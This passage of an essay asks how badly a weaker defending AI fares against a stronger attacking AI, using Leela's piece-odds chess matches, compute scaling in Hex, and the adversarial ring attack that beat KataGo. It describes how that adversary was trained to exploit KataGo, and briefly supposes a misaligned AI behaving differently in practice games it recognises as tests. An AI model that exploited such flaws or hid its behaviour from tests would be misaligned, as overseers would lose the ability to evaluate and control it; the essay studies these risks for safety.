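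Awonder Liang, rated 2687, played Leela at knight odds in December 2024. The announcement *Leela vs GM Awonder Liang* called him the highest-rated player ever to take knight odds from an engine in a recorded match. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, played the first knight-odds match at classical speed, with an hour per player plus 30 seconds per move. Kaufman reported Benjamin's result in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), along with nine blitz games by Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world.

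In the table, a time limit of 3+2 means each player gets three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move.

| Opponent | Time limit | Leela wins | Draws | Leela losses | Opponent's score | Opponent avoids defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navara, March 2024 | 5+3 to 3+1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 70% | 80% |
| Lenderman, 2024 | 15+10 | 14 | 2 | 2 | 17% | 22% |
| Liang, December 2024 | Slower than 3+2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 63% | 100% |
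| Liang, December 2024 | 3+2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 20% | 40% |
| Benjamin, January 2025 | 60+30 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 56% | 88% |
| Caruana, January 2025 | 3+2 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6% | 11% |

Navara and Liang had almost the same rating and took the same handicap, and both played some of their games at 3+2. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) lists those games separately, with Navara scoring 75% in six and Liang 20% in ten. By the Elo formula, Leela with that handicap went from 190 points below such a player to 240 above, a gain of about 430 points in under nine months. With so few games and two different opponents, the true gain could easily be about 200 points higher or lower. But it is much larger than the 30 points or so that a year of ordinary engine development has added in Pohl's tests.

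### How much the clock matters

Leela plays its moves in a second or two whatever the time limit, so a longer limit helps only the human. Liang lost no games at the slower speeds and won none at 3+2 (three minutes plus two seconds per move). Navara won both of his games at 5+3, scored 4.5 out of 6 at 3+2, and drew one game and lost the other at 3+1. At 1+1, an early version of the program won 178 games and drew two against players with an average Lichess rating of 2560, according to *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*.

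The best evidence at slow time controls comes from an event in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Nineteen strong players faced the chess engine Leela at a chess club, under supervision and for prize money. Most games gave the human an extra rook, and the time control was 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five of the 31 rook-odds games, against players with an average rating of 2166. It ran on one home graphics card while playing up to 12 games at once.

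That result amounts to a performance rating of 2321, the rating an ordinary player would need to expect the same score. Against grandmasters from the world's top 50 at blitz speeds, mostly 3+2, the same program with the same handicap had a performance rating of 2909. The Jerusalem players had about 25 times as long to think over a 40-move game, and the program's rating against them was nearly 600 points lower, or about 125 points for each doubling of their time. This rate is only rough because the two groups of opponents were very different, but it suggests that a slower defender gains a lot if it can force the contest to proceed at its own pace.

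The players in Jerusalem scored 29% at rook odds but won or drew 42% of their games. Drawing also required less accurate play than winning. On Lichess's accuracy measure, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's choices, nobody won with less than 97%, while some players drew with 94% and others lost with 90% to 92%.

Some of these draws came easily because of the program's tuning. It is tuned for an opponent who is a fair match at the given odds, so it often allows a draw by repetition when the opening goes badly. An attacker that gained nothing from a draw would keep playing, and the defender would probably win more games and also lose more.

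### Rooks, queens and how far the handicap has grown

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, tried three handicaps in 2025. He drew a match of very fast games with an extra queen, lost 14–2 with an extra knight, and lost 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. Kaufman noted that Nakamura had expected the rook to help more than it did.

Kaufman has since revised the usual piece values for the starting position. Counting the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1, he puts a knight at 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. These values also fit titotal's results. They make two bishops worth three points more than a rook, instead of the usual one point more.

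Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which Leela gave up its queen for the opponent's knight. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player with a high enough blitz rating to score more than half the points over 30 games. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played at three minutes per player with no added time, or similar limits. Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move, and masters and grandmasters played more than 400 further games. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 at blitz, finished ahead, by 20 points to 14. The runner-up scored 25 points to Leela's 32, and nobody else came close to an even score.

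Beating Leela at these odds took more than 70 moves on average. Xiong had a losing record on his first day and credited practice against the queen-odds program for his later success. A defender that gets only one contest would have no such practice.

For players below master level, Gillen's *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* collects games at 14 handicaps, from two missing knights to a missing queen and two rooks, and sorts them by speed and by the human's rating. The sample is large for some handicaps and tiny for others, and one person who played over a thousand games distorts one group. Gillen thinks the figures overstate Leela's strength because people who win consistently tend to stop or move on to a harder handicap, while people who lose keep trying. Many people also copy the program's fast pace and play worse than usual.

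Even so, a large enough handicap lets nearly anybody win. A commenter on the post who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess beat the program within about ten tries when it had no knights or bishops.

### Why a piece is worth more to a stronger player

Handicap stones are worth more to strong Go players than to beginners, and Kaufman finds the same with extra pieces in chess. In a passage that titotal quotes, he estimates from his own experience of quick games that an extra knight offsets a rating gap of about 1,000 points near the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster. Among average eight-year-olds, he estimates that it offsets perhaps 50 points.

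His explanation is that weak players blunder pieces all the time, so they soon lose an extra one. A master rarely blunders a piece and knows how to turn an extra one into a win.

The table converts his estimates into expected scores. The last column shows the expected score for a defender just 100 Elo points weaker than its opponent, if the knight's value depends only on the level of the player who receives it.

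| Player with the extra knight | Gap the knight offsets | Expected score at that gap, without the knight | Expected score with the knight when 100 points weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| International master, about 2400 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 99% |
| 1800 | 600 | 3% | 95% |
| 1400 | 400 | 9% | 85% |
| 1100 | 300 | 15% | 76% |
| 900 | 200 | 24% | 64% |
| Average eight-year-old | 50 | 43% | 43% |

A master and an eight-year-old who each face an opponent rated 100 points higher have the same expected score in an even game, 36%. If each starts with an extra knight, the master almost always wins, while the eight-year-old is still the underdog. The same head start therefore helps a defender far more if it makes few gross errors, and a reliable defender only slightly weaker than its attacker should need much less than a knight.

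Stockfish's evaluation scale shows roughly how much less. On this scale, a lead of 1.0 means a 50% chance of beating an equal opponent, and a 38-month lag in engine development was worth 0.24 in the earlier estimate. In the next table, the older engine gets a head start.

| Older engine's head start | Older engine wins | Draws | Older engine loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 97.7% | 2.1% |
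| 0.5 | 2.4% | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 1.0 | 23% | 77% | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 79% | 21% | Under 0.01% |

A head start of 0.5 cuts the older engine's chance of losing at least once in 20 games from 35% to about 4%. To win, it needs a lead of well over 1.0. Both leads are far smaller than an extra knight.

These figures assume that the newer engine plays normally. If it had trained to exploit the older one, as Leela's odds networks train against imitations of people, the same head start would protect the older engine less. Kaufman's tests against other programs suggest that such training would help the newer engine, but nobody seems to have measured how much it helps against an engine of nearly equal strength.

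Kaufman's estimates also suggest that the rating values from titotal's experiment are too high. If a knight is worth about 300 rating points to a player rated 1100, a rook should be worth perhaps 400, far below the experiment's 1,800. Differences between human and engine ratings may explain part of the gap. The rest probably comes from how badly Stockfish plays with pieces missing.

### How far the first estimate was off

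A rough comparison suggests that Leela Chess Zero is much stronger than Stockfish when each plays without its queen. titotal, whose Lichess rating for games of moderate length was 1600, won 90% of games against Stockfish without its queen. That implies a rating of about 1220 for Stockfish at those odds. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that its program is rated 2000 to 2700 without a queen, depending on the time limit. Even at the low end of that range, a player rated 1600 would have an expected score of only 9% against it.

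A specialised engine was therefore at least roughly 800 rating points stronger than Stockfish with the same pieces. The comparison relies on ten games and on ratings that may not share a scale, but the difference is too large for either problem alone to explain. titotal's 90% figure came from an engine that was not built to play with pieces missing, so it was a poor guide to how much a queen is worth against a specialised engine.

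Gillen recommends a few games against Leela to anyone who strongly holds the common view that structural advantages, such as more territory or equipment, usually beat intelligence in a conflict. That seems fair, although a large enough structural advantage wins in the same games. Miles's claim that the details don't matter is wrong, because the result depends on which pieces are missing, how long each side can think, how strong the weaker side is and what the stronger side has trained for.

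The amount of material a defender needs can also change quickly. At roughly three minutes per game, an extra knight (3 points on the usual count) was plenty for Navara in March 2024. By mid-2025 an extra rook (5 points) was too little for Nakamura, and in March 2026 Xiong won narrowly with a queen for a knight (6 points). The players and exact time limits differed, and the trend can't continue forever, because an engine with only a king can't win. But a defender that had measured its safety margin against the attacker of early 2024 would have had about half the material it needed two years later.

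## Hex: how much a shortage of computing power costs

Most of the gaps described so far came from better methods and more hardware at once. Isolating the effect of computing power requires keeping the method fixed, training many programs with different amounts of computing power and playing them against each other. Andy Jones did this in 2021 with the board game Hex, in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*.

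In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each player owns one pair of opposite sides, and the first to connect their two sides with a chain of their tokens wins. A full board always contains a winning chain for exactly one player, so Hex has no draws.

### Two hundred networks and a perfect opponent

Jones trained about 200 neural networks with a version of AlphaZero, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The smallest network had a single neuron and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 copies at intervals during training and recorded how much computing power (compute) had gone into each. Every copy then played each of the others 1,024 times, half with each colour, for about 700 million games.

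Hex on small boards has an advantage over chess and Go because researchers can measure skill against perfect play, which a program called MoHex achieves on boards up to 9 by 9. Jones set perfect play at a rating of zero, so every other rating shows how far a player falls short of it. The best of the trained agents scored about 50% against MoHex.

For each board, Jones looked at the best rating that any agent reached with a given amount of training compute. With very little compute, agents play no better than random. The best rating then rises by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, until it levels off at perfect play.

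On the 9 by 9 board, random play is about 2,000 points below perfect play. At 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, closing that gap takes about 10,000 times as much compute, so the experiment can't show the effect of larger ratios.

### What twice the compute buys

Jones summarizes the slope by saying that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of its games. Odds of 2 to 1 correspond to 400 × log₁₀(2), or about 120 Elo points. If every doubling adds that much, Bradley–Terry strength is proportional to compute, and an agent with ten times its opponent's compute has a 400-point advantage and wins ten games in eleven.

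The measured slope is steeper than the two-thirds rule implies. At 500 points per tenfold increase, doubling the compute adds 150 points and wins 70% of games, and ten times the compute gives odds of winning of about 18 to 1. Neumann and Gros also noticed the mismatch. They calculate that strength in Jones's data grows as compute to the power of about 1.3, whereas the rule implies a power of 1.

| Attacker's compute relative to defender's | Defender wins, two-thirds rule | Defender wins, 500-point slope |
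|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% | 30% |
| 5 times | 17% | 12% |
| 10 times | 9% | 5% |
| 100 times | 1% | 0.3% |

The difference hardly matters to the attacker, but it nearly halves the defender's chances at a tenfold shortage.

The slope also depends on whom the agents play. Jones worried that Elo's assumption that rating gaps add up might have distorted the result, so each agent also played 64,000 games against a single top agent. The ratings were noisier and the slope was 600 points, which means a defender with a tenth of its opponent's computing power would win 3% of games.

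Jones compares the two-thirds rule to a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 20 numbers and the other draws ten, each of the 30 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two-thirds of the time. Perhaps each Hex agent has a pool of strategies that grows with its compute, and the side with the better strategy wins. Jones calls the resemblance "serendipity" on the evidence so far, which seems right, especially as the measured slope doesn't quite fit the toy game.

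### The same shortage on a harder board

Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so the same shortage of compute can leave a player's win rate unchanged on one board and reduce it to nearly zero on the next size up.

Suppose a defender has just enough compute to play perfectly on a 7 by 7 board, and the attacker has ten times as much. Jones's fitted curves give these results:

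| Board | Defender's distance from perfect play | Attacker's distance | Rating gap | Defender's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 by 8 | 430 | 0 | 430 | 8% |
| 9 by 9 | 860 | 350 | 510 | 5% |

The attacker's extra compute is useless on the smallest of these boards, where both sides already play as well as possible, but on the largest board neither side does, and the defender's whole shortage of compute lowers its win rate.

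Even a 50% win rate doesn't make the defender safe, because whoever moves first in Hex can force a win, as in Connect Four. A perfect defender therefore still loses every game in which a perfect attacker moves first.

### Trading training for thinking

In all the results so far, each agent searched only 64 positions per move. Jones then varied the search from one position to 512 and found that, on the 9 by 9 board, an agent trained with ten times the compute can play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the compute during play. A defender with a weaker model can therefore make up for it by running more hardware during the contest.

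| Defender's share of the attacker's training compute | Extra thinking needed to draw level |
|---|---|
| One half | 2.3 times |
| One fifth | 6.6 times |
| One tenth | 15 times |
| One hundredth | 225 times |

This could suit a defender that can't afford a large training run but owns many computers. But the defender has to pay for the extra thinking on every move, whereas it would pay for training only once. The attacker can also pay for more thinking, which restores the gap.

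Fogelson and colleagues point out that ratings in Jones's experiment also level off as the search grows. If the attacker already searches 64 positions, a defender can search at most eight times as many within the tested range, which ends at 512, and that offsets only a sixfold shortage of training. Jones's agents also all used the same method, so this trade-off between search and training may not hold against an attacker with a better design. AlphaGo Lee, for example, lost to AlphaGo Zero despite running on more hardware.

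A tight time limit can help the weaker model. Neumann and Gros gave Connect Four agents a fixed amount of compute per move. A larger network uses more compute to judge each position, so it can examine fewer positions. Playing strength increased with network size only up to a point. An attacker that has to act quickly may therefore benefit less from its largest model.

### Flatter slopes in other games

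With the exponent of 0.55 found in Connect Four and Pentago, a player with twice the compute wins 59% of games, instead of the 67% or 70% in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why their exponent is so much lower than the one in Hex. They suggest the cause could be the choice of games or the networks, since they kept the number of layers constant while Jones varied both depth and width. They also did very little tuning, and warn that tuning could change the exponents.

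Larger networks don't always play better. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained agents on checkers and on Oware, a traditional seed-sowing game. As network size increased, the agents improved at first, then got worse. Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the decline did not start at perfect play. In both games, many lines of play lead to the same few late positions, so these appear often in training. The larger networks evaluated those positions more accurately but became worse at evaluating the early positions that matter more.

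Older chess and Go programs provide a much longer record. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared ratings with the computing power programs used during play. Across 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019, ten times the computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points. For 104 Go programs since 1990, the figure was 246. The Go ratings are based on opponents' ranks and handicap stones. They use the European scale, where 100 points is one stone, so 246 points means about two and a half stones and doesn't translate into a fixed expected score.

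| Game | Elo points per tenfold compute | Score with twice the compute | Score with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, measured slope | 500 | 70% | 95% |
| Hex, two-thirds rule | 400 | 67% | 91% |
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | 242 | 60% | 80% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 59% | 78% |

The chess row is a different kind of evidence from the others because, over those decades, programs gained both faster computers and better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings and other factors 12%. But when two causes rise together, this calculation attributes most of their combined effect to whichever one it includes. They themselves cite a study that found a modern chess program could have matched Garry Kasparov, the world champion at the time, on an ordinary 1994 desktop processor. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer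 to do that a few years later.

The trend also predicts the strength of any particular program only roughly. Chess programs typically fall about 180 points above or below it, the same difference that a nearly sixfold change in compute would make. Go programs typically fall nearly 400 points above or below it, equivalent to about a fortyfold change.

### Why a doubling buys less in top-level chess

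Chess engines allow a cleaner test because a tester can run the same program at two speeds. rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* reports such tests for 11 engines in 2021. The table shows how many Elo points three of them gained from each doubling of their average time per move.

| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
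| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 36–44% |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 65–76% |
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 83–89% |

Doubling the computing power helps Fruit about as much as it helps a Hex agent under the two-thirds rule. Fruit gained 121 points from a single doubling, while Stockfish 14 needed 16 times the thinking time to beat a copy of itself by that margin.

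The gain from each doubling can also shrink within one engine. In *Doubling of time control*, fastgm played Komodo 9.3 against itself through eight successive doublings, with 3,000 games per match. The first doubling was worth 144 points and the last was worth 51.

Much of this shrinkage comes from draws. Hair reports in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* that the gain per doubling falls much less when draws are excluded. The 2021 tests are consistent with this. With two seconds per move against a copy of itself with one, Fruit won 48% of its games and lost 13%, or 3.6 wins for each loss. Stockfish 14 won 13% and lost 2.6%, or about five wins for each loss, but most of its games were draws.

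Draws help a defender a great deal in chess. When Stockfish 14 had two seconds per move and its opponent had 16, it won 1% of the games, drew 75% and lost 24%. Hex has no draws. There, a side with an eighth of its opponent's thinking is at about the same disadvantage as one with a sixth of the training, and at the measured slope it would lose nine games in ten.

Testers have been too quick to predict where the gains would end. Kai Laskos, a regular in the Komodo thread, expected another doubling to add nothing at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800, with every game drawn. Engines then reached that level and still lost occasionally. In a later post in *Doubling of time control*, Laskos (2020) withdrew the general claim because the gain depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating system treats draws.

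### One year behind

The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute of leading AI systems grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a defender one year behind has a fifth of the attacker's compute. Under the two-thirds rule, the odds against the defender are 5 to 1, so it wins one contest in six.

| Relation between compute and strength | Rating gap after one year | Defender's expected score, one year behind | Two years behind | Lag that leaves the defender 10% |
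|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, measured slope | 349 | 12% | 2% | 13 months |
| Hex, two-thirds rule | 280 | 17% | 4% | 16 months |
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | 169 | 27% | 12% | 27 months |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 154 | 29% | 15% | 30 months |

The calculation needs all of these assumptions:

1. Algorithms don't improve, so the attacker's only advantage is compute.
2. Compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and the defender has what the attacker had a year earlier.
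3. Both sides spend their compute equally well, for example on networks of a suitable size.
4. Both sides think equally hard during the contest.
5. Both play better than random but are still well short of perfect play.
6. The contest resembles a single game from an even start, with no draws.
7. A slope measured in a board game also applies to a conflict between AI systems.

The first assumption is certainly false. AlphaGo gained about 600 points from a new type of network alone. If better algorithms also tripled the effectiveness of each unit of compute every year, and the attacker kept them secret, a year's lag would mean a fifteenfold shortage. Under the two-thirds rule, the defender would then win 6% of the time instead of 17%. Fogelson and colleagues assume in their model that all developers share such improvements, but they acknowledge that leading companies may keep some to themselves.

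If we relax the fourth assumption, the defender could make up for its fivefold shortage by thinking 6.6 times as long, at Jones's exchange rate, provided the attacker didn't also think longer.

The last assumption is the main reason not to read the table as a forecast. Nobody has measured how much computing power affects the outcome of a conflict between AI systems, and the slope for such a conflict could easily be outside the table's range. Jones trained an agent to perfect play on the largest board in under three hours on one graphics card, which is far less computing power than it takes to train a modern AI system.

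Jones found that curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and that the predictions improved with each board added. If contests between AI systems also have small versions, such as attacks on a test network, researchers could measure the slope there first, though the larger contest might still work differently.

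## KataGo's defeats by far weaker opponents

In 2022, a Go program that a human novice could beat won 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. It was trained with roughly 14% of KataGo's compute. A program with that share of its opponent's training compute should win about 8% to 12% of its games, based on the slopes measured in Hex.

### How the adversary learned to win

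Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program they call the adversary solely to beat KataGo. KataGo had learned Go by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. The adversary started as a random network and played about a million games against fixed copies of KataGo. It first played early versions that didn't search ahead, then moved on to stronger versions with more search once it was winning often enough.

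When planning a move, the adversary could also run KataGo's network on any position to check which reply KataGo favoured. It had no access to the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who can run a copy of a program can query it in this way.

The first successful adversary exploited a scoring rule. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained on, a game ends when both players pass, and stones still on the board count even if they are doomed. The adversary got KataGo to pass while a few of its own doomed stones still kept KataGo's territory from counting. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

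But when they repeated the training against the patched program, the new adversary found a completely different method, which also worked against the unpatched version. The table gives the new adversary's results against the unpatched KataGo. A visit is one step of KataGo's search, roughly one position examined before a move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
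| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes stronger than any human at a little over 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware. The last two win rates could easily be off by ten percentage points, because each comes from only 50 games.

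An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much compute as KataGo, won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The final version used 14%. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on possible defences, uses a higher estimate of KataGo's compute, which lowers the 14% to 10%.

### The ring that KataGo could not judge

A Go player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a connected ring around some of the adversary's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. For a long time KataGo could save the ring with simple moves that someone with a few months' practice might find. It usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring and the game, often until just one move before.

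Rings like this are very uncommon in normal play, so KataGo had little opportunity to learn about them. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network passes information along the connected stones without detecting when it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. Nobody has confirmed this, but the ring shape clearly matters. In one position, Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing the colour of a single stone. The change didn't affect who was winning, but it dramatically altered many KataGo versions' evaluations of the position.

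Search corrects a bad evaluation only if it reaches the capture. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move at 1,600 visits. At 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them.

The adversary partly offset KataGo's deeper search by setting longer traps. In games against KataGo with little search, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. After the adversary had trained against deeper search, the average was 8.4 moves in its wins against KataGo with ten million visits. Each extra move multiplies the possible continuations, so a slightly longer trap can offset a large increase in search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it didn't find a correct move even with a billion visits.

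### A human learns the method

One of Wang's co-authors, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. This player won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot, the strongest bot available on the online server KGS.

The player also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. By the rough estimate given earlier, three stones would offset AlphaGo Zero's lead over the best humans, and a professional with nine should practically never lose to anyone. The nine stones didn't protect KataGo because it didn't detect that the ring needed defending.

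Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Human players have also used the method to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai.

### Three results that no rating can fit

The adversary itself reached only about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank, after more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS. If we treat that as a European rank, the European rating formula predicts that such a player would win about one in two million games against a top professional, and KataGo is stronger than any professional.

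The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. These results are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the table, the 97.3% is a measured result, and the other two scores are assumptions for a fairly experienced amateur. The last column comes from the Elo ratings that best fit the three results if every pair plays equally often.

| Pairing | Score of the player named first | Gap implied by that score alone | Score predicted by the best-fitting ratings |
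|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary against KataGo | 97.3% | 623 | 52% |
| KataGo against amateur | 99.9% | 1,200 | 54% |
| Amateur against adversary | 90% | 382 | 44% |

Elo gaps add up, so following them around the loop would put the adversary about 2,200 points above itself. The best-fitting ratings avoid this contradiction by putting all three players within 40 points of each other. But they then predict close games in three very one-sided pairings, and wrongly make the adversary the favourite against the amateur.

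The adversary's rating also depends on whom it plays. If it plays only KataGo, its rating is more than 600 points above KataGo's, but if it plays the public, it gets a beginner's rank. KataGo's own networks are rated by games against each other, and those games rarely contain rings of stones, so a tester could add millions more such games without discovering the weakness.

Most weaknesses don't make ratings this misleading. In mirror Go, for example, a player copies the opponent's moves on the other side of the board. This occasionally beats a program, but over a long game the program usually makes a good move that happens to break the symmetry. The ring attack is much more reliable because a player can set it up repeatedly without an exact sequence of moves. It also wins the game outright, even when the program uses a lot of search. Ratings are poor predictors of the result between two players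 when one has a flaw like this, the games used to calculate its rating rarely exposed the flaw, and the opponent has had a chance to find it.

### Do cycles disappear at the top?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are rarer among the strongest players. They compare a game to a spinning top whose height represents skill and whose width represents how common these cycles are. The top is widest at middling skill, where many styles of play beat some rivals and lose to others. It narrows towards the strongest play, where skill matters more than style, and towards the very worst, because few strategies lose to everything.

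The researchers found this shape in nine games. *JiangJun* (2023), a paper on a program for xiangqi, or Chinese chess, found the same shape in more than 10,000 games from an online platform. Cycles were most common in the middle of the rating range.

Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that games like Go contain enormous cycles. In a long game, two players can use their early moves to tell each other which strategy they are playing, while either side can still win. They can then play on to the result assigned to that pair of strategies, so any pattern of wins and losses is possible, including a cycle. In Go, each player can send at least 1,000 bits this way, enough for a cycle of 2^1000 strategies. These strategies are weak, and humans would be unlikely to play them.

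A program can be better than every human without being near the top of the game, so KataGo's defeats may be compatible with the spinning top theory, though they seem to contradict it. Wang and colleagues present them as evidence against the idea that strong programs should be mostly transitive. In a simplified version of the theory, strategies fall into layers, and each strategy beats everything in the layers below. Three players who beat each other in a cycle must then share a layer, so KataGo belongs in the same layer as an amateur and a 17-kyu program.

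A collection of ordinary games may show few cycles among strong players because none of them trained to beat one particular opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that training can produce weak, highly exploitable strategies that still beat the opponents they trained against. Even if cycles are rare among strong players, that rarity gives little protection to a defender whose attacker is deliberately looking for one.

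### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings of stones. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo when KataGo searched before moving. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired network. The retrained adversary won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and seven out of 40 at 100,000, still by capturing rings.

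Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two other defences. They trained a new adversary against each defended program.

| Defended program | New adversary's method | Adversary's compute as a share of the program's | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Gift of two stones | 6% | 512 | 91% |
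| Same | Ring | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, also trained on both of those attacks | Ring | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Ring, trained separately | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| New program with a transformer network | Ring | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from taking one back. KataGo's developers added this attack and the new ring attack to its training, which cut the win rates of those two adversaries to 0% and 3% in the same tests. But Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older adversary to the May 2024 network with 293 GPU-days of extra training, less than 1% of the compute used to train the network. The adapted adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits, and its win rate in the table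 is 56%.

For the nine-round defence, the researchers alternately trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary and the adversary to beat the latest KataGo. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to stop them. Each side could generally beat all of the other's earlier versions, so whichever side had trained last usually had the advantage.

The transformer program was a test of whether KataGo's type of network caused its weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might lead it to misjudge large groups. The transformer program had the same weakness, so the cause may be training through self-play, or something more general about neural networks. The 467% figure for the adversary's compute relative to the transformer program's is misleadingly high, because the program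 had little training and most of the adversary's compute had gone into the earlier attack on KataGo. Adapting the adversary took about 73% of the program's compute.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The original adversary had won 97% at 4,096 visits against the undefended KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also cite another team's hybrid of the two network types, which was more robust but still vulnerable. The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, the month KataGo's developers began releasing a larger design, so these results don't show whether current versions still have the weakness.

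### Who gets to practise against whom

A defending AI far weaker than its attacker could still win if it found a flaw like KataGo's, but an attacker could also find such a flaw in a defender, even one whose rating looked more than sufficient. In both cases the gap in general ability is a poor guide to the result, which depends a lot on which side can practise against the other beforehand.

The attacker may have a better opportunity to study its opponent than the defender does. A defence that protects many computer networks has to be widely deployed, so an attacker could probably get a copy or at least test it repeatedly. The defender may not know that the attacker exists until the conflict starts.

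The situation is reversed if the misaligned system's developers still control it. They could let a defending AI practise against a copy and inspect the weights, which Wang and colleagues' adversary had no access to. However, KataGo always played to win, while a misaligned AI might behave differently in practice games if it recognised them as tests.

Practising against a similar system helps an attacker less than practising against the target itself, but it can be enough. The original adversary had never trained against ELF OpenGo and won only 3.5% of games against it. If it played 20 games and the results were independent, it would have a 51% chance of winning at least one. A defender that has to succeed every time would gain almost nothing from a trick that works so rarely.

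Routine updates may not remove a flaw either. One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries could beat every KataGo network of one design released over almost a year, until Wu added its attack to KataGo's training. All of these adversaries trained against fixed copies of KataGo. A defender that kept learning during the conflict would be harder to exploit. Tseng and colleagues suggest this approach for future defences, but it would help only if the defender survived the first successful attack.

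Another option is to combine defenders that have different weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur could find the right moves against these attacks almost every time, if someone who knew where KataGo would go wrong said when to take over. A much weaker partner could therefore have prevented these losses. Adding another Go program might not have helped, because many of them misjudge the same rings.

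## Counting to 21 and language models: when a test stops separating AI systems

KataGo's rating hid its weakness because ordinary games rarely exposed it. A test can also hide a difference in ability by being too easy or too hard, since systems that all pass or all fail look the same. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found both effects in a counting game. Scalable oversight means using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones.

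### A game with a winning trick

Two players start from zero and take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running total. Whoever says 21 wins.

Working backwards from 21 gives the winning strategy. A player who says 16 leaves the opponent a choice of 17, 18, 19 or 20, and can reach 21 from any of them. Similarly, saying 11 guarantees 16, saying 6 guarantees 11, and saying 1 guarantees 6. So the first player says 1, then answers each move by adding whatever number makes the two additions sum to 5. For example, if the opponent adds 3, the first player adds 2.

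Anyone who knows this wins every game they start. If two players both know it and take turns starting, each wins half the games, even if one is much cleverer.

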